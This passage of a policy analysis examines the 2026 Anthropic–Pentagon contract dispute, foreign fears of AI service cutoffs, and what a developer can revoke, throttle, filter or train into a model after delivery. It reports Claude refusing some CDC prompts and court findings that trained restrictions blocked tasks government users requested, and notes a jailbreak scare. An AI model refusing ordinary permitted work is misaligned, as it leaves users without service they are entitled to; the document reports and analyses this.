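Michael thinks Anthropic's motives were partly of this kind. He told Pirate Wires that the company leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who oppose Trump. This is his interpretation, and he was the other party to those negotiations. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart after the dispute became public, so refusing brought Anthropic some commercial benefit. But Anthropic also told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither the benefit nor the possible loss shows why it refused.

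Ordinary business provides firmer evidence. The CMA's findings on Microsoft's software licences, for example, show a provider using its control over a product to steer customers towards its own cloud. Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine's army relies on, gives one man similar power.

An executive can also do harm by being sincerely wrong. Thompson doesn't trust Amodei's judgement on national security, and cites Amodei's wish to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He argues that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If China can't have the chips, it loses less by destroying the factories, and if AI will be as powerful as Amodei says, China also gains a reason to destroy them. Thompson may be wrong, but training language models doesn't make anybody an authority on Taiwan, and a supplier with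 a veto could act on its view anyway.

Limits agreed in advance are the most useful reply to concerns about a company's motives. A public rule written before any particular dispute and applied to every customer leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions. The company still chooses the rule, though, and can rewrite it when the contract comes up for renewal. Being able to buy elsewhere limits the damage from one supplier's bad motives, unless the other suppliers share them. Buying elsewhere can also introduce new motives to worry about. For example, one of the Pentagon's additional suppliers is Musk's company, SpaceX.

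The reply that checks on the executive are weak is less effective against this argument. Officials can abuse their discretion too. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Judge Lin found in August that the designation she reviewed came from a desire to make a public example of the company. This is a reason to distrust the government's use of its power, but it doesn't show that a company would use the same power better.

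### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson agrees with Luckey about democratic oversight but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". He begins by arguing that international law matters only where somebody can enforce it. Nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, then a company that controls it and tells the military how to use it is building a rival to the military, and the United States will not tolerate one. Unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, he concludes, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

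AFPI has since used Anthropic's warnings in a similar way. In November 2026 it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses (Foretek, 2026).

Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the US military, and he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. In a follow-up, he wrote that the rapid growth of Anthropic's business made a compromise with the government more important. The blog Birchtree objected that his case comes down to the government having the guns. His case is plausible as a prediction, and the designation is some evidence for it, but it is incomplete as a justification because showing that a state would crush a rival doesn't show that it should. To show that it should, Thompson needs Luckey's argument about democracy.

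Buying from another supplier does not answer this argument, since the powerful company would still exist, and limits agreed in advance would not weaken the argument either. Doubts about Congress and the courts, however, matter most here. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a President who controls it without limits could be as hard to restrain as any company, which is the danger Forethought describes. Thompson wants the power to rest with an elected President and Congress, but an "any lawful use" clause gives it to the President's department until Congress passes a law.

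## The case for ending the dependence

Citizens of other countries don't vote for the American President or Congress, so whether Amodei or the President has the final say matters less to them than the fact that either could stop a service they rely on. Many legislators and officials outside the United States have concluded that no company or foreign government should be able to halt their governments' work, however good its reasons are today.

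An American order in June 2026 gave supporters of ending the dependence an example. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety limits, had made Fable a cybersecurity risk, while Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption before later reversing the order. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising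 global concerns* (2026) quotes Emmanuel Macron, the French president, as saying "we won't buy any models made by these companies" if somebody could switch them off overnight.

The order is good evidence that Washington can cut off its allies at a few hours' notice. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would do so to coerce them, because the order was not an attempt to change any ally's policy.

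### Who wants independence

The European Commission had published its tech sovereignty package nine days before the order. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that run hospitals and energy grids, in the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to be sure that "nobody has a kill switch", TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech* reports.

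The proposal itself is more modest. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* reports that Virkkunen insisted the EU was "not closing anyone out", though she wanted Europeans to serve very critical sectors such as defence. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. So the Commission wants to protect the most critical sectors and would leave most government computing open to American suppliers.

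Some legislators worry about companies as well as about Washington. In January 2026, 45 British MPs proposed a motion listing the risks of depending on a few digital suppliers. The risks quoted in Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* include sanctions, the withdrawal of a service and "unilateral changes in service terms", which a supplier can make without an order from anybody.

European technology companies, which sell the alternative, make the same case. Christakis quotes Benjamin Revcolevschi, chief executive of the French provider OVHcloud, who compared the cloud to a water tap and asked what would happen if it were closed. The Swiss email company Proton published a survey in which 74% of European business leaders feared an American cutoff, and recommended European services on the same page. According to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*,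 CISPE, the association of European cloud firms, complained that loopholes in the Commission's package might let the big American providers stay.

These firms may be right about the risk, but their commercial interest affects which remedy they prefer. A rule that favours European owners brings them customers, while one that makes it easy to change supplier would protect a ministry against any one provider, including a European one, without guaranteeing these firms any business. The Atlantic Council has similarly warned that choosing vendors by nationality may put European economic interests ahead of systems that work together.

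### Intentions change while the dependence lasts

Britain's tax authority recently gave AWS a ten-year contract worth £473 million to manage tax data, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Any ten-year period includes at least two American presidential elections, and AWS could change its leadership or its terms several times. A buyer who trusts the people now in charge is also relying on their unknown successors. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, put this argument to Parliament in January. In Computer Weekly's *Campaigners urge UK to develop digital sovereignty strategy*, its programme manager James Baker compares relying on American companies to buying all of a country's energy from one foreign state.

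Small risks add up over such periods. If the chance of a cutoff were 2% in any one year, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Nobody knows the real figure, but it may be far below 2%, because suspensions of core digital services have been rare and narrow, as Christakis points out. A government might still pay to avoid a small risk if the loss would be severe, as it does when it stockpiles vaccines.

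Domestic governments change too, which makes this argument awkward for anyone who also wants a check on abuse. Brazil announced a state-run government cloud in 2024. An operations director at Serpro, one of the two public companies that run it, said the data would stay in public data centres, managed by state technicians. A foreign company would find such a cloud harder to switch off, whether for a good reason or a bad one. If the Israeli intelligence unit had kept its recordings on its own servers, Microsoft would have had nothing to disable. Supporters of independence can reply, as AFPI does in the American case, that a country's own courts and voters should restrain its government, but this works only where courts and voters have the power to do so.

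### Caution without a cutoff

A customer that fears a cutoff may change its behaviour before anybody threatens one. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor's office put much of its effort into guessing what would happen if Microsoft withdrew, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) by Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies the court's use of technology. Thorne also says the sanctions slowed the office's work for the first few months but did not stop its investigations.

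The court's experience therefore shows that uncertainty wastes time, but not that it makes an institution give up a policy, which advocates of independence fear more. That would be hard to detect, because a government that drops a plan to avoid trouble seldom announces it. Cristina Caffarra, who founded an industry campaign for European technology, says the Commission weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington. She has an interest in stronger rules, and Nolan, who reports her remark, does not connect that pressure to any threat to withdraw services.

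Some of this caution is useful. Reuters reported that the court was backing up its evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw its services. Backups like these also weaken any later threat to cut off service.

### Promises a provider cannot keep

American providers have responded to European fears by pledging to fight suspension orders in court and by offering sovereign clouds, which are designed to stay under the legal and operational control of the customer's own country or region. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) argues that these measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it. They can't prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU negotiated with the White House in June over access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic couldn't lawfully restore access by itself.

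As Chavez explains, the power to stop a service comes mainly from sanctions and export-control laws, while the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a provider holds abroad. Politicians often blame the wrong law for shutdowns. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, called the CLOUD Act a legal "kill switch". Data demands and shutdowns also need different remedies. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, but the keys are no help once the service has stopped.

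A promise from Washington is worth more than one from a company, but Washington can withdraw it. Within two weeks of the June order, American officials told an Indian delegation that access to technology, once provided, would not be cut off, according to S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry. He reported this with some hesitation, saying "I think that was an assurance" (Patel 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). In the same round of interviews, he called for at least three or four trusted sources of supply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Only Congress can repeal the laws that permit cutoffs, Chavez notes, while any administration can drop a promise that rests on an executive order. Other buyers would notice a broken public promise, though, which gives an administration some reason to keep it.

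### How much independence is possible

A new owner does not remove every foreign supplier. Chavez points out that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software or models and need American updates. Brazil's government cloud also relies partly on technology from global suppliers. The economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta, director of the Portulans Institute, argue in ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026) that only the United States and China are building everything from chips to models. They call a national laboratory able to match the leading developers "unaffordable in fact" for all but a couple of states. India imports all its AI processors.

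They propose a coalition instead, with computing in Taiwan and South Korea, energy in the Gulf, research in Europe, and data and engineers in India. Adding suppliers lowers the risk of losing service if they can replace one another, as with Krishnan's three or four suppliers, but raises it if each provides a different essential part, as in this coalition. Suppose that each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If any one of them can do the whole job, the customer loses service only when all three withdraw, a chance of 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If each supplies a different essential part, one withdrawal is enough, and the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The coalition would therefore give more governments the power to stop the work, unless several members could supply each part. Three American suppliers would not provide the protection of the first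 arrangement either, because they share a home state and their withdrawals would not be independent.

Matching the best models may be unnecessary for much of what governments do. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller models that need less computing, and questioned whether an all-out race makes sense if the gap is only a few percentage points. This is convincing for sorting tax letters but less so for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the better model. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, focused on cyber defence in his appeal to the G7 in June. The Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) records him saying that democratic nations should have such models to protect critical systems. He was asking for access to American models rather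 than proposing to do without them.

The Commission's package targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud and AI, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that local providers shielded from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow large. A ministry would then have a politically reliable supplier but a worse service.

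### Keeping the dependence and governing the cutoff

Christakis accepts that dependence creates vulnerability but rejects the idea that each country should build its own isolated system. Each would have to pay the same fixed costs and would lose the benefits of scale. Isolation can also weaken security, because an isolated system benefits less from a global network's rapid patching and shared defence. A national system would still need updates from abroad, so conflicts between one state's sanctions and another's laws would return.

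He proposes that democracies agree on when and how a state may interrupt digital services. His model is the OECD's work on government access to data held by private companies, which requires a legitimate aim, proportionate means, independent oversight and a way to seek redress. For sanctions, the agreement would define which digital services are covered and let authorities consult each other quickly. It would also keep essential and humanitarian services running and give due process to anyone who loses service. Europe would have to accept limits on itself, since its own sanctions list led to the Nayara cutoff.

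Chavez has a similar plan but would start with commitments by Washington to trusted partners, including notice and a narrow list of permitted grounds. He cites satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. This is stronger than a promise not to degrade the signal, because the new satellites won't be able to. The precedent is harder to apply to sanctions law, which has no comparable capability that could be removed as easily.

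Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because it matters most when relations between two countries collapse, which is also when the stronger one is most tempted to ignore it. Christakis admits that current politics does not favour sweeping accords, but wants lawyers and diplomats to prepare for them anyway. Chavez would let Washington move faster in an emergency, and officials alarmed by a jailbreak would probably claim there was one. Even so, his rules would have required them to justify cutting off every foreign national at once, which might have spared most users in June. A country with no realistic prospect of its own AI industry could also get this protection sooner than it could become independent.

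### Where the three positions part

Supporters of withholding, opponents of a private veto and advocates of independence disagree partly about values, but also about five matters that evidence can help settle:

1. How much control does a provider keep after a government starts using its product? A provider that keeps none cannot stop an abuse. It cannot disrupt an operation either, so both the hope and the fear depend on the answer.

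2. Who prevails when a provider and a government disagree? Opponents of a private veto worry that the company might win. Those who want suppliers to help prevent a coup need it to be able to.

3. Does withdrawal change what a government does? Anybody who defends it as pressure needs a yes. The complicity argument survives a no, since it concerns only the company's own conduct. If governments rarely give in, the case for independence rests on the damage an outage does.

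4. Do those who control the power use it arbitrarily, or on another state's behalf? Frequent abuse by companies would strengthen the case against a private veto. Cutoffs that home states order would strengthen the case for independence, and do little for the view that American officials should have the last word.

5. Can a government afford independence, or at least a second supplier that could take over quickly? If it can, a refusal by one company is not much of a veto and a foreign order is less dangerous. An abusive government could buy the same protection.

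## What a provider can switch off once a government depends on it

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By August the government had stopped defending that claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. A month later, as Mondaq (2026) reports, a federal appeals court held that Claude could still constrain the military because of how Anthropic trains it.

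Both findings can be true. It is easier to see why after looking at arrangements in which the provider controls much more.

A government may use the same hosted model as the public, a separate cloud region that the provider runs for government customers, or a model that another company has installed in its own cloud. It may also hold the weights itself on an air-gapped system. The table shows what a model's developer can typically do in each case, assuming the developer also runs the machines in the first two.

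| What the developer can do | Public hosted model | Government region it runs | Another company's cloud | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | Within minutes | Within minutes | No, but the cloud company can | No |
| Slow the service | Yes | Yes | No, but the cloud company can | No |
| Add live filters | Yes | Yes | Only if the cloud company installs them | Only if the customer installs them |
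| Change or retire the model | Yes | Yes, subject to any approval rules | No | No |
| Withhold the next model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train in refusals before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A public hosted model

Every request a program sends to a hosted model includes a key, a long string of characters that identifies the account. The provider's servers check the key before passing the request on. To cut off a customer, the provider marks the key or the account as invalid. From the next request on, the program receives only errors, so staff notice immediately.

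Access to an AI model can end quickly, as it did when American agencies cut themselves off from Claude. On the afternoon of Friday 27 February, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, Judge Lin recounts, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The health department also announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The Department of War gave itself 180 days. Any agency can block a login quickly, but the military had probably built far more around the model.

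Throttling is slower and harder to recognise. Providers cap how many requests a customer can make in a given period, and they can lower these rate limits at any time. If an agency puts 12,000 documents a day through a model and its limit is 15,000, nobody would notice a cut to 12,000, but a cut to 9,000 would put the agency 3,000 documents further behind each day. After ten days the backlog would be 30,000, more than three days' work at the new rate. An office sorting tax letters could tolerate that for a while, but a team defending a network against an attack needs answers in seconds, so a long queue would be as disruptive as an outage.

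A provider can also send requests to a smaller model, which gives worse answers without producing an error message. The customer can detect this by running the same test questions every week and comparing the results. Without such a test, the customer may blame its own staff or the network. Hidden throttling can do damage, but it makes a poor threat because a customer that doesn't know the provider is degrading its service has no reason to change its policy.

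Models also change for ordinary reasons, and this can happen even when a ministry is on excellent terms with its provider. Customers usually choose a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others point to whichever version is newest, so a customer using one of those may unexpectedly get a different model. Providers eventually retire even fixed versions, because every model they offer takes up expensive hardware. They usually give weeks or months of notice, and the customer then has to rewrite and retest whatever relied on the old model's particular behavior.

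Finally, the provider can add filters, which are separate programs that examine requests or answers and can block them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. A provider can tighten a filter without retraining the model, and the customer then gets refusals to requests that used to be answered. Filters also give the provider some information about what the customer is doing, so it has the best chance of finding abuse under the same arrangement that gives it the most power to stop it.

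### A government region that the provider runs

Large cloud companies run separate regions for governments, with their own data centres and accounts and often with security-cleared staff. This separation excludes other customers and makes the data harder for outsiders to reach. But the provider still operates the machines, so it can do almost everything to a government that it can do to a customer on its public cloud. The Israeli intelligence unit reportedly had a segregated area of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft still disabled some of the unit's services.

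A government's dependence on an AI provider mostly changes the procedure for updating or retiring a model. The government may insist on approving each new version, or on months of notice before the provider retires one. These terms slow down a provider that keeps to its contract, but it can still stop the service. Security certification doesn't prevent that either. In June 2025 Claude received the highest US certifications for cloud work with unclassified data, but these cover how well a service is secured, and its operator still controls it.

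If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the cloud provider must send a request to the customer's own key device before it can read a stored file. As Chavez points out, this doesn't keep the service running. It also protects less when the customer uses a hosted AI model, because the model can't in practice work on encrypted text. The customer has to decrypt every document it wants the model to read.

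Many customers also keep their encryption keys in a service that the same cloud company runs. If the company suspends the account, the customer loses access to the keys too, and may be unable to read its encrypted backups, even those stored elsewhere.

### Claude Gov in other companies' clouds

Claude Gov is a family of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Department of War has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describe a process in which Anthropic does little after the first step:

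1. Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud companies and the department test its security and its performance. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to feedback.
3. If the model passes, the department puts it into operation. From then on it is static. Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.
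4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests. It cannot patch the old one as a software company patches a program.

Anthropic can't see what officials ask Claude Gov. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. The company therefore had no technical means of detecting any use of Claude Gov by the department for mass surveillance, and no means of stopping it. Its two exclusions were promises by the customer, so anyone who hoped Anthropic would prevent abuse was relying on the department's honesty or on somebody inside it talking to a journalist.

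These facts come from two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not do harm. The government had strong reason to contradict them, and its own staff and contractors ran the systems, but it offered no evidence against them. Michael said the department was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any such changes.

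The findings are about Anthropic, however, and another company still runs the cloud. That company can suspend accounts or stop machines, just as the provider can in a region of its own. If a government gets its model this way, the developer can't switch it off but the cloud operator can. The developer and the operator may not be wholly separate either. In April 2026 Anthropic told the appeals court that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of its stock. A shareholding doesn't mean that either company would switch off a customer on Anthropic's behalf, but a ministry should know about it before treating the developer and the operator as independent.

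Once a model is deployed, Anthropic can withdraw only the permission to use it. It could declare the licence over, and the contractor would have to stop using the model or risk a lawsuit. That would take weeks or months to have any effect, and the military might well keep running the model in the meantime.

Michael complains that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. If they did propose this, Anthropic's answer would have determined whether the contract permitted a task, but it would not have changed whether Claude Gov complied with the request or refused it. Michael still had reason to dislike the idea, because a commander who respected the contract would have had to wait for somebody to answer the phone.

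### Weights on an air-gapped system

On an air-gapped system, the supplier delivers the model weights and supporting software on physical media or through a one-way link. Government staff scan the files, test them and install them. The supplier can't revoke a key or lower a limit because it can't send commands to the system.

A supplier can build a control into the software before delivery. Commercial programs often check for a valid licence. Some contact the supplier's server at intervals and stop, or lose some of their features, if they get no reply. Isolated systems have no connection, so their suppliers can use a licence file with an expiry date instead, and withhold service by not sending a new file. The customer can plan around that date, and can look for hidden expiry dates by setting the clock forward on a test machine. Digital certificates, which the parts of a system use to recognise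 each other, also expire.

Model weights contain no clock of this kind. They work as long as someone has a program that can load them and hardware to run it on. That program, or the database or operating system beneath it, may have a licence check. Claude Gov presumably has no licence check that Anthropic controls, since nobody disputes that Anthropic cannot shut it down. The department cannot assume the same of the other suppliers whose software surrounds the model.

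Running a whole cloud without a connection is harder than running one model. In an ordinary cloud, the vendor's engineers constantly watch the service, diagnose faults and install patches. In a disconnected one, government staff do this work using software packages and instructions from the vendor. If the vendor stops supplying them, the service continues, but known faults stay unpatched and each repair takes longer. Eventually something may break that the government's staff can't fix. How soon that happens depends more on whether the government has hired enough good engineers than on what the vendor intends.

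### Refusals built in by training

Even on an isolated system, the developer has already influenced what the model will do. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the responses the developer prefers more likely. If the developer discourages help with a certain task, the finished model tends to refuse that task wherever it runs. This tendency is spread through the same weights that let the model translate or write code, so a customer can't remove it by deleting a single line. A customer that holds the weights can weaken it by training the model further, if it has the skill and the contract allows it. A customer that reaches the model through a contractor's platform may have to ask the developer for the change.

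In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. People who study dangerous pathogens probably ask questions that call for caution in a public model. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's response.

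In the commercial version, a filter that runs during use can block a prompt, or the model can refuse it because of its training. A provider can loosen a filter for one agency fairly quickly, but removing a trained refusal may require more training or a different model.

The CDC's trouble shows that a government can lose part of a service without anybody having decided to withhold it. A ship's crew in the middle of an attack could not ask for a fix and wait, as the CDC could. The government cited the episode repeatedly in court, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, because the company fixed the problem once it knew. The episode also did not involve Claude Gov.

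### Influence before delivery and control afterwards

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that restrictions in Claude had kept it from doing things that government users asked for. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear, he wrote, that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

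The two courts mostly considered different stages. Judge Lin's findings describe a model that Anthropic has already delivered, while the majority was largely concerned with what Anthropic puts into a model before delivery. A provider that can't switch off a delivered model can still limit what the next one will do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints an April order in which the appeals judges noted that the department relied on regular updates with safeguards built in. They asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery.

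Anthropic can influence future versions of Claude Gov, but it cannot install them itself, as a phone maker does when it updates millions of phones overnight. It can only offer a new version, which the department tests and can reject. The word "updates" can therefore mislead in accounts of the court's reasoning, which, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, relied partly on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates to the software.

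Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce its usage policy on the department by technical means, but Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions through training. Training can enforce a rule only when the model can recognise a breach. An analyst who asks Claude to match a list of phone locations with home addresses need not mention that the phones belong to Americans. Claude, even if trained to refuse mass surveillance, might help with this request and then refuse a permitted task because the analyst described it clumsily. So Anthropic can't use training to make the department keep its promises, but the training can interfere with the department's work, whether or not Anthropic intends it to.

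Good intentions don't remove that risk. As Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well and thought its motives beside the point. How serious the risk is depends largely on whether testing would reveal an unwanted refusal before the model goes into service. Suppose a model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of some important kind, at random. The chance that a set of test prompts misses the problem entirely is

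0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% with 1,000 prompts

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% with 3,000 prompts

A department that tests heavily should catch most refusals that are common enough to matter. It could still miss one that only an unusual situation triggers, because more tests won't help if none of them include that situation. The government relied on this kind of uncertainty in its appeal. According to Whitford (2026), in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*, it argued that model development is opaque and fast, and that it no longer trusted the developer.

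The opacity limits testing, but every developer's models share it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that its own tests were missing anything. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, distinguished sabotage from a company openly building safety restrictions into its products. Openness also makes testing easier, because a customer who is told which tasks a model will refuse can write tests for those tasks and similar ones.

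### When the updates stop

A customer that turns down new versions, or whose supplier stops offering them, keeps a model that slowly becomes less useful as everything around it changes. A deployed model's weights stay the same, so it can't "drift" in the sense Michael used in his memo, where he warned that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

A model that is no longer updated has no information about events after its training. Officials can make up for some of this by supplying recent documents with their questions, which takes extra work. Attackers learn which prompts get around the model's limits, and nobody trains a version that resists those prompts. New hardware and software may not run the old model without adjustments. Meanwhile, other countries move to better models. These problems matter most in cyber defence.

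Withholding updates is therefore a much weaker threat than a cutoff, at least at first. For the hypothetical ministry in the first section, a 90-day cutoff cost $180 million. Suppose that it keeps its old model instead, and that the damage starts at nothing and grows by $2,000 a day. Over the same 90 days it loses about

½ × $2,000 × 90² = $8.1 million

which is less than a twentieth as much. The longer the ministry takes to switch, the more this comparison changes, because the damage grows with the square of the time. If it takes ten times as long, the loss is a hundred times as large.

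By this reasoning, the Department of War faced little risk from Anthropic's technology during the 180-day transition, since a model that received no updates would lose only a little of its value in that time. Trump nevertheless threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. He may not have known that Anthropic couldn't switch the model off remotely. Or officials may have wanted its engineers on hand because the model could still go wrong in ways that its developer understands best.

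## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms for a new contract, but it never cut off the department and repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The government ended the relationship and also tried to stop other agencies and private companies from dealing with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reviewed those measures and reached different results.

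The fullest account of events is in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin drew it from emails, government files and sworn statements by Anthropic executives. The only description of the decisive meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Officials who attended could have contradicted her in court but did not.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

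American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon therefore had contracts with three other developers before the dispute began, although Anthropic's models were the first used for classified work.

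Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which a Pentagon security agency had granted after vetting the company for 18 months. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force at the time, and nobody in the department had called them a security risk.

Those restrictions were looser than those for public users. By January 2026 the policy for the department's work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

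On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to all AI suppliers by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every one of the department's AI services contracts. This made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule and other suppliers could have asked for one too.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department on military operations. But Anthropic also maintained that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better test results could resolve concerns about reliability but not this objection, so the department had some reason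 to doubt that Anthropic would ever accept its clause.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for a hard line against AI abuses in democracies, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports cited unnamed sources about the talks, and Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the publicity.

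Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. By Heck's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

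The first threat implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using, while the second implies that the government can't do without it. The threats make sense together as bargaining tactics, because each made it harder for Anthropic to refuse. They are much harder to reconcile as a judgment about security, and this inconsistency later counted against the government in California.

### The directives and the designations

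Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and similar agencies six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, which barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the order prevented a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised that part of the order, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

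Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defence companies.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once: section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second directly in the D.C. Circuit. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had to win only one of the two cases to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

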